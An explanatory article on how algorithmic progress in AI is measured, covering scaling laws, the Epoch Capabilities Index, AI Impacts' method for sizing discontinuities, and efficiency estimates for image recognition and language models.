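# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI, and telling whether a model release breaks the trend

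## What is measured, and what counts as a discontinuity

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It comes from better network designs, training methods and data, and published estimates of its speed range from a factor of under 2 to about 60 a year. Forecasters use those estimates to judge how soon AI systems might reach a given ability, and how long a leading company or country can expect to keep its lead. The same measurements help show whether a new model that scores far above its predecessors breaks the trend or continues it. The score alone is not enough to tell, because a gain of 60 percentage points on a test may be a year's ordinary progress or a real break, depending on how scores on the test change as models improve and how fast models were already improving.

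### Compute and the scaling curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer performs these operations once, but the finished model uses running compute (also called inference compute) every time it answers, so total running compute grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Running compute has mattered more for test scores since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a model can score higher when it is allowed to work for longer, even if its training hasn't changed.

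Scaling laws are the regularities that connect compute with performance. Put training compute on the horizontal axis, with each step along it standing for a tenfold increase, and performance on the vertical axis. Models built to one recipe then fall roughly on a rising straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the line as

C = k · log F + b

where C is the model's capability, F its training compute, k the amount of capability that each multiplication of compute buys, and b the height of the line. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. On their scale, that makes a tenfold increase in compute worth about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

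Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes an innovation such as better data filtering as shifting the whole curve of performance against training compute to the left, because the new recipe reaches the old performance with less compute. If the old recipe needed 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs a quarter of that, the compute-efficiency gain is 4. A developer who still spends 10^24 FLOP now gets a better model, one that would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP under the old recipe. Researchers call that larger figure effective compute, defined as training compute multiplied by the compute-efficiency gain.

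In the equation above, an innovation raises b, and a rise of Δb cuts the compute needed by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Because k is in the exponent, a small error in k changes this factor a lot. Estimates of k from the three Llama families were between 0.12 and 0.20, a range wide enough to change the estimated yearly rate severalfold.

All of this assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, and they may not be. Epoch AI points to experiments that compared a modern transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gain from an innovation like this depends on the amount of compute, so any figure for it should state that amount. It also means that if progress is measured from released models, a field that invents nothing for a year and only builds larger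 computers can still appear to have made algorithmic progress, because an old invention yields larger gains at scale.

Some studies report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. The yearly factor is 2^(12/h), where h is the halving time in months. A halving time of 8.4 months means 1.43 halvings a year, which gives a yearly factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. The gap between published yearly rates widens with compounding. Over three years, 2.7 times a year comes to about 20 times, while 10 times a year comes to 1,000 times.

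### Why the same performance gets cheaper

The cost of a given level of performance can fall for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Chip makers sell more operations per dollar each year, which lowers the cost of each FLOP but not the number of FLOP needed. Better algorithms and data reduce that number. Competition can also reduce the seller's margin. A company that wants market share may sell access close to cost or below it, so customers pay less without any technical change. As an invented example, suppose the price of a fixed level of performance falls to a twelfth of what it was, with cheaper hardware accounting for a factor of 1.5, less computation for a factor of 4, and a thinner margin for a factor of 2. Treating the whole price drop as algorithmic progress would overstate that progress threefold.

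Epoch AI argues that better data may account for most of the measured gains, and so prefers the term "software progress". One way to get better data is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Distillation saves compute for the developer of the second model, but only because someone has already trained the first, and a count of the second model's FLOP leaves out that earlier training.

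Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an existing model can do. Distillation is an extreme case. The simplest way to measure catch-up progress is to fix a capability level, list the models that reached it, and plot how the smallest training compute among them falls over time. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It assumes little about how compute relates to capability, but each line is usually based on only a few models, and occasionally a line has an absurd slope, such as a 30,000-fold fall per year.

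Frontier progress, unlike efficiency progress, is the rise in the best performance that any model achieves, regardless of cost. More spending can push the frontier up with no gain in efficiency, and the cost of reproducing last year's best model can fall sharply while the frontier hardly moves. Estimates of efficiency progress also depend on the choice of models. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was a gain of about 6 times a year when they tracked the most capable models at each date, and about 9 times a year when they tracked the models with the best capability for their compute. Claims that a cheap model has "caught up" and that an expensive one has "pulled ahead" therefore need separate tests, and both can be true in the same month.

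### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Each of these measurements needs a number for performance, but a single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, can provide a useful one for only a short period. A benchmark is too hard for every model when it is new and often too easy for all of them a year or two later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to cover a longer period by combining benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

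The method comes from educational testing, where examiners had to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory treats a score as the outcome of a contest between the ability of the student and the difficulty of the paper. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. Above that point the score climbs towards 100%, below it the score sinks towards 0%, and the slope governs how abruptly this happens.

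The slope explains why scores on some benchmarks seem to jump suddenly. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. The same rise in score can therefore reflect ECI gains that differ by a factor of nearly three.

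Benchmarks can share a scale because some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model has a score only on an easy test, a new model has a score only on a hard one, and a third model scored 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts the third model 22 points above the difficulty of the easy test and 14 points below that of the hard test, so the hard test is 36 points harder. If the old model scored 50% on the easy test and the new model scored 50% on the hard one, the new model is 36 points more capable, even though the two never answered the same question. The real calculation does this for every model and benchmark at once and also estimates the slopes. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in the index over time is not built into the method.

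The benchmark scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is. Predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and every difficulty, because C − D doesn't change, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. The starting point and unit therefore have to be chosen, as they were for the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande at 0 and its slope at 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. Differences between scores are meaningful, as are ratios between rates of change. Epoch AI says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though this holds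 only to the extent that the S-shaped curve correctly describes how scores respond to capability. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled human would need.

Because the fit is statistical, Epoch AI reports scores with 90% credible intervals. It leaves out models with fewer than four informative results. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Scores also shift slightly, perhaps by a fraction of a point, whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the index, even for models with no new results.

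The index's larger weakness is that it reduces a model's capabilities to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests the use of images. A specialised model can excel in its field and still score low on the index. Developers can also tune models towards well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

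### Sizing a jump in years

The most developed precedent for defining "clearly above trend" comes from outside AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for abrupt jumps in the history of technology to learn how surprised people should be by one in AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate.

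The researchers take a metric, such as the longest bridge span, and collect the record figures with their dates. For each new record, they decide what the previous trend was, usually linear or exponential, and compute its average rate. They divide the new gain by that rate to get the number of years the old trend would have needed, then subtract the years that passed. In their example, the last record stood at 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and five years later a new development reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years had passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

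AI Impacts measures from the last record, so it sensibly does not count a return to the trend as a discontinuity. If a field makes no progress for a century and then suddenly advances to exactly the level the trend predicted, the calculation gives zero.

A jump of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" in this scheme, and one of 100 years or more is "large". A new point needs at least two earlier ones to establish a trend. The researchers use their judgement to label a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. If the earlier data were sparse or erratic, almost any next point would miss the line, so a miss would be weak evidence of a discontinuity. A single surprising point does not change the baseline. If progress seems to have sped up for good, a new, faster trend starts only at the third point.

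AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends. The researchers found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them and a large one in 15. Of the 88 discontinuities they found, 20 passed the robustness test, and 14 of those were also large. Ten events produced those 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, which put explosive power per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of its trend.

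The researchers went looking for jumps, asked the public for suggestions and offered a bounty, so their collection contains many technologies that somebody already thought abrupt. They call these frequencies a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. Even with that selection, 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of ten years or more. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had no such jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, is often credited with starting the current era of AI. Its error rate did not count as a discontinuity either, although the earlier record covered only two years.

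### A jump or a change of slope

Some of the historical jumps came near the start of a lasting rise in the rate of progress. In 1987 physicists found a material that superconducts at a much higher temperature than any before it. The discovery was 140 years ahead of the trend, and over the longer term the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the yearly gain in the record then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

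The difference between a jump and a change of slope matters to forecasters because the old rate resumes after a pure jump, leaving the field ahead of the former trend by a constant amount, while after a change of slope the lead keeps growing. If progress doubles in speed, the field is three months ahead of the old trend after three months and nine months ahead after nine. At the three-month mark, this looks the same as a one-off jump of three months. Only later releases can distinguish the two, which is why AI Impacts waits for the third point.

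Statistical tests for a change of slope fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and compare their slopes. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated capability scores. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months. But in simulated histories with a constant rate, it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. Because the breakpoint is fitted to the data, the method tends to place it where noise has changed the slope most. They recommend using the test to prompt further investigation, not as the only basis for a conclusion.

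A recent case shows that what counts as a discontinuity also depends on the metric. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of unseen text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the newest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a two-line fit to these figures, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

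This ratio does not show that capability is growing seven times faster. OpenAI notes that nobody knows the lowest loss the data allow, and that equal steps in loss may correspond to larger and larger steps in ability as models approach it. Loss also doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning at length before an answer, which may be why the ECI sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while the fitted line for pretraining loss kept the same slope until 2026. OpenAI attributes the recent steepening mostly to long-running investments in research and computing, and to a smaller extent to AI systems automating the work.

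### Adapting the test to AI

AI Impacts' lowest category of discontinuity, a jump of ten years' progress, is too large to be useful for current AI models. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model would have to score 140 points above the trend to qualify, while GPT-5 scores only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It makes more sense to measure discontinuities in months. A model that scores 7 points above the trend is six months early, which is a long time in this field because companies replace their best models more often than that.

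Measurement error matters more when the differences being measured are small. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138 points. At 14 points a year, that width equals more than four months of progress. For o1, the interval is just under 3 points wide, or somewhat more than two months. A release that appears to be two months early may therefore only reflect noise in the index.

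A test therefore needs a prediction interval, which is the range in which the next result should fall, with a stated probability, if the old trend continues. This interval is wider than the uncertainty about the trend line, because individual models would scatter around the line even if we knew it perfectly. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate the frontier's speed at 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That range covers uncertainty about the line but not the scatter. A prediction interval also produces false alarms, since one result in twenty should land above a 90% interval by chance even if the trend hasn't changed.

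Choosing one metric from many is harmless if the analyst does it before the release, and much less so otherwise. If a new model has results on 41 independent benchmarks, and each has a 5% chance of landing above its interval when nothing unusual has happened, the chance of at least one apparent breakthrough is 88%. Real benchmarks are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but companies will still tend to feature the most striking chart in their announcements. AI Impacts had the same worry about metrics that someone could construct to contain a jump. Its example was the rate of seltzer deliveries to a researcher's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop.

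The baseline leaves the most room for argument, because its starting date, its shape and the choice of models included can each create or remove a discontinuity. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola (a curve that steepens towards a limit) that AI Impacts also fitted. The choice of period can have a similar effect in AI. A gain of 7 ECI points is six months of progress at the rate since September 2024, but 14 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning.

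An analyst can at least fix the rule before seeing the result and leave the model being tested out of the fit, since an extreme point pulls the line towards itself and makes its lead look smaller. Cotra and colleagues' chart of pretraining loss shows an internal OpenAI model but doesn't use it to draw the trend lines. AI Impacts' third-point rule is harder to apply to AI models. The records AI Impacts studied were mostly years apart and came from separate projects, while AI companies often release several versions of one underlying system within months. Epoch AI's table of leading scores, for example, has separate rows for o3 and o3-pro, two versions of one OpenAI model. An analyst who counted both towards the three points would be declaring a new trend from what is essentially one piece of evidence.

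## Image recognition: the falling compute cost of matching AlexNet

The first clean measurement of algorithmic progress in modern AI came from image recognition. Earlier studies of chess and Go programs estimated how much of the improvement in play came from better hardware and credited the rest to software. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, instead held performance fixed and counted the operations that each newer network needed to reach it. Their result covers only networks from 2012 to 2019, but most of its problems recur in estimates for later models.

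### AlexNet as a fixed target

ImageNet is a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 it had a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*, the best entry of 2010 had an error of 28.2%, and no team got below 25% in 2011. AlexNet, entered in 2012, had an error of 16.4%. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and they trained it on two gaming graphics cards in under a week.

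AlexNet's accuracy was a convenient target because researchers kept using the same images for years afterwards, and because almost every serious network that followed could reach it, usually early in training. Researchers could therefore measure the compute needed to match it without extrapolating. Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, somewhat below the contest result. They had retrained AlexNet from public code and tested it on a single central crop of each image, whereas the contest team had averaged the predictions of several networks over several crops.

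### Counting the operations

Training compute in this test is the number of operations per picture, times the number of pictures in one pass through the training set (an epoch), times the number of epochs needed to match AlexNet. All the networks learned from the same 1.28 million pictures, so the number of pictures cancels when two networks are compared. Some results follow, with AlexNet's compute set to 1.

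| Network | Epochs needed | Billion operations per picture | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 1.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 0.45 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 0.23 |
| MobileNet_v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| ShuffleNet_v2_1x | 20 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.023 |

Multiplying training epochs by operations per picture gives 69.3 for AlexNet (90 × 0.77) and 1.56 for EfficientNet-b0 (4 × 0.39), a 44-fold reduction. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per picture, while ShuffleNet saved more on operations per picture. VGG-11 eventually became more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it counts as a step backwards on this test.

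A 44-fold fall is 5.46 halvings, since 2^5.46 is about 44. Seven years are 84 months, and

84 / 5.46 = 15.4 months per halving.

Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. The difference hardly matters, because both figures come to about 1.7 times a year.

The comparison with hardware assumes that the cost of an operation halves every two years, which is how OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* defines Moore's law. Over seven years, that would make each operation about 11 times cheaper (2^3.5). Combined with the algorithmic gain, training a network to AlexNet's level should have become roughly 500 times cheaper. The factor of 11 is idealised, and OpenAI notes that the price of computation had recently been falling more slowly. Training costs can also fall much faster than either trend. Entrants in the DAWNBench contest cut the cost of training to the higher accuracy of ResNet-50 from $2,323 to $12.60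 in less than a year, helped by cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the chips. The number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold in about four years.

The factor of 44 depends on some seemingly minor training decisions. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, with a halving time of about 17 months. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, mattered more. On the standard schedule it drops tenfold after 30 epochs, and many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. The EfficientNet figure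 came from its designers, who had shortened the network's warm-up phase from five epochs to one.

Still, the rate was similar at a second level of accuracy, with the compute needed to match ResNet-50 halving every 17 months. Progress in translation was much faster. After three years, the transformer matched an earlier system, Seq2Seq, with 61 times less compute, a halving time of 6 months. Hernandez and Brown also found fast gains in Go and the video game Dota 2, but they warn against treating these as comparable because they covered a year or less and came mostly from one research group each. OpenAI planned to keep a public record of such results for vision and translation in a repository, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), which opened in April of that year and was last updated in June.

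### A regression over 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, retrained nothing. They collected 124 published ImageNet models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its year, its training compute and the number of pictures it learned from. Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, for which only the first guess counts. In simplified form, and leaving out random error, the formula is

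accuracy = S(U) × S(V)

U = a₀ + a_year · (year − 2012) + a_compute · ln(compute)

V = b₀ + b_year · (year − 2012) + b_data · ln(data)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. U describes how far compute takes the model and V how far data does. Each curve stays between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either holds accuracy down however plentiful the other is. Compute and data are multiples of AlexNet's, which makes both logarithms zero for AlexNet itself.

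The doubling time comes from asking how long a researcher would have to wait to gain as much as doubling the compute would give today. Doubling compute raises U by a_compute · ln 2. Waiting t years raises it by a_year · t. Setting the two equal gives

t = ln 2 × a_compute / a_year.

With the central estimates of 0.154 for a_compute and 0.159 for a_year, t is 0.67 years, or about 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report a slightly higher figure of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months, because they refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and took the mean of the results. If the compute needed halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

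They also divided the improvement between any two models among algorithms, compute and data, by changing one factor at a time in every possible order and averaging the results. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, about 65% of the improvement came from algorithms and the rest from compute. Between later models, only a quarter to a third came from algorithms. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives rough overall shares of 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data.

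Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool for advanced AI, uses the nine-month figure as its baseline rate of efficiency gains. The figure is also close to the 8 months that Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* later found for text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a somewhat faster rate of about 4 times a year, which was a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

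### Why the interval is so wide

A nine-month doubling time implies a gain of about 670-fold over seven years, and the ends of the interval imply gains of 10-fold and 13 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain falls within this range, but the range is so wide that almost any guess would too.

One reason is that 124 models are few for a formula with this many unknowns, and most date from the later years. Very different sets of coefficients fitted the data about equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the resamples, depending on the exact formula, the fit switched from one set to another. Later models also tend to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of compute.

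The doubling time is also a ratio with a_year in the denominator, so it is very sensitive to a_year when a_year is small. The interval for a_year runs from 0.028 to 0.212. If a_compute stays at its central value, the doubling time is 6 months at the upper end of that interval and nearly 46 months at the lower end. The published interval for the doubling time does not extend as far at the slow end because the two coefficients tend to move together. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume a constant rate of progress, and say their data are too poor to show whether it was constant.

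### Why the two methods disagree

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time of 9 months, compared with 16 in the earlier study. Their main explanation for the difference is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Older designs can reach an easy target with moderate extra compute, so better algorithms save less. An old design may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or may never reach it. In their own formula, the halving time falls from 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy to 6.7 months for 80% and 0.67 months for 88%.

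The tenfold range is real, but it explains little of the gap. Nearly all of the range appears between 84% and 88% accuracy, close to a ceiling built into the formula. With AlexNet's data and the central estimates, S(V) was about 0.86 in 2012, so a network from that year could not have reached 88% with any amount of compute. AlexNet scored about 63%, and at 60% the formula still gives less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. When Hernandez and Brown checked a harder target, ResNet-50's level, they found slightly slower progress, at 17 months.

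The second explanation is that retrained networks benefit from modern software, so comparing them misses part of the progress. This probably applies to the retrained AlexNet, which Hernandez and Brown believe had better starting values than the original. It's less convincing for faster software libraries, which Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise. Faster libraries shorten a training run without changing the number of operations, so they should matter only where a researcher inferred the operations from the running time.

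Differences in what the studies compared seem at least as important. At each date, Hernandez and Brown took the network that needed the least compute to reach the target, and counted only the compute used up to that point. Erdil and Besiroglu used each model's published accuracy and the compute for its whole training run. They also excluded networks designed by automated search, which would remove EfficientNet, the endpoint of the 44-fold gain. The direct count is better supported because it uses networks that actually reached the target, but it covers only one modest level of accuracy. The regression covers a wider range and supports a much less precise conclusion, that image recognition became between 1.4 and 10 times more efficient each year.

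### What a fixed target leaves out

The 2020 study measures progress only from AlexNet onward, so it leaves out the advance that AlexNet itself made. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump in accuracy equaled 3, 4 or 6 years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the scale used for the error rate. Nobody knows whether the methods of 2011 could have matched AlexNet, or how much compute they would have needed. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the uncounted efficiency gain behind a new capability may be 100-fold or more. In Go, for example, simply enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing method, might have taken over 1,000 times as much compute to reach the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. They therefore think 44-fold may severely underestimate progress in image recognition over the period.

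A low target also hides methods that help only at large scale. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train, a tiny amount by later standards. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gave a miniature vision transformer the same compute as an image network from 1989 and got poor results, though transformers are among the best image models at large scale. Such methods may account for most of the progress in language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain there to the change from LSTMs to transformers. A low target can also count gains that are of little use to anyone building the largest possible model. For example, shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy made it 2.1 times more efficient on this test.

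The 44-fold figure also excludes the compute used to find the methods. EfficientNet's designers used architecture search, in which a program tries out many candidate networks, but the figure counts only four epochs of training the chosen network. Other advances have reduced the compute needed for development by making networks train reliably under a wider range of settings, so that researchers waste fewer runs. Hernandez and Brown did not try to add up the compute used in development, and the total needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, including development, may have fallen by more or less than 44-fold.

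## Language-model training from 2012 to 2023

Researchers cannot easily repeat the AlexNet count for language models. Few teams tested their models on the same text throughout the period, results from before 2017 are sparse, and many papers leave out basic facts such as the number of parameters. The two main estimates therefore use less direct methods to measure the same quantity, the fall in the training compute needed for a given performance. In 2024 a team at Epoch AI fitted an equation to published results and calculated that better algorithms had improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. A year later, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that gain by testing well-known inventions one at a time and using published estimates for others. They could explain less than a hundredfold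 gain. Most of the disagreement depends on whether an invention helps a small model as much as a large one.

### One equation for 231 models

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and their colleagues at Epoch AI collected more than 400 language models, most of them from about 200 papers. They could use a model only if they knew its publication date, its number of parameters, the size of its training set and its loss on one of three standard collections of text. That left 231 models. Their starting point was the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 along with a model named Chinchilla:

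L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training set. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The other letters are constants.

The team then added time. They assumed that a parameter or a token does more work each year, and replaced N and D with effective quantities:

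N_eff = N · e^(a·t) and D_eff = D · e^(b·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates of algorithmic progress for parameters and data. With b at 0.69, for example, the same amount of text would go twice as far each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In terms of doubling times,

1/T_compute = 1/T_parameters + 1/T_data.

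If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 (invented figures), effective compute would double every 8.

The team compared about 90 versions of this equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The version they chose gives each of the three texts its own A and B, uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three, and sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Its median halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. Ho later reported in an Epoch AI newsletter that updated data had widened the range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, with the central estimate unchanged.

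The 22,000-fold gain is a projection of these rates from 2014 to 2023. Small differences in the halving time change it a lot. Nine years at 8.4 months per halving give about a 7,400-fold gain, while the 7.8 months that the team found by pooling its ten best equations give about 15,000-fold. Epoch AI called its extrapolation naive because the dataset contains no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold gain. The team also warned that some older inventions may stop helping as models grow, and that some newer ones may do little for small models.

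The 22,000-fold gain from algorithms was smaller than the gain from physical compute used for training, which grew about a million-fold over the same years. Together they increased effective compute 22 billion-fold, and on a logarithmic scale, 58% of that growth came from using more physical compute. The team also divided up the improvement in loss itself, using the averaging method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for images. Larger models and datasets explained 60% to 95% of the improvement, and algorithms explained 5% to 40%. The share from algorithms was about 41% between a simple recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but only about 7% between a transformer of 2018 and GPT-3.

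### Removing one invention at a time

If a steady supply of inventions produced a gain this large, removing them from a modern model should make it thousands of times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In an ablation experiment, they replaced one modern component with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

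| Newer method | Older method | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a rule for updating the parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.87 |
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
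| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains were generally smaller than those claimed in the papers that introduced the methods. The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate ones. Reversing four of the changes together made the model 1.33 times less efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives 3.43. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 16.7, but the measured gain was 6.3. One likely reason is that the older components suited one another, so an outdated part does more harm among modern parts than among other old ones.

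Some methods are hard to test at this size. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, uses only part of the network for each token, and the routing is difficult to get right in a very small model. The researchers therefore took a twofold gain for this method from the literature. Another published estimate suggests that a poor method of splitting text into tokens can increase the compute needed for training by 68%. The experiments account for less than a tenfold gain and the literature for less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

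### How a steeper curve looks like invention

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the amount of compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The advantage from the smaller inventions did not grow in this way. Reversing four of them in a modern transformer barely changed the rate at which it improved with compute.

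The fitted curves show how quickly the advantage grows. In a revised version of the paper, they are

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the assumed floor under the loss. To find how much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer, set the two right-hand sides equal. The ratio between the LSTM's compute and the transformer's then grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

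Training compute at the frontier has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Even if nothing had been invented after the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM would therefore grow by a factor of 4.2^0.39, or about 1.7, every year. Gundlach and colleagues give 63% a year, from a slightly different fit. Epoch AI's equation uses the same exponents for every design, so it can't represent a curve that became steeper. Large training runs also tend to be recent, so the equation can easily attribute the extra gain to the passage of time, making it look like the product of new discoveries every few months.

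The yearly rate also depends on the older design chosen for comparison. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero.

The second scale-dependent change concerned how developers divided compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the two should grow about equally, a rule that became known as Chinchilla scaling. Developers who had followed the earlier advice trained models that were too large on too little text. The waste was barely noticeable at the compute budgets Kaplan and colleagues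 could test, but it grew with scale. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the older rule needs 1.1 times as much compute as the newer one at 10^18 FLOP, 1.8 times as much at 10^21, and about 7 times as much at 10^23.

Together, the experiments, the formula and the literature estimates imply a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23 times a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 2,700-fold of this, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. The revised version lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year.

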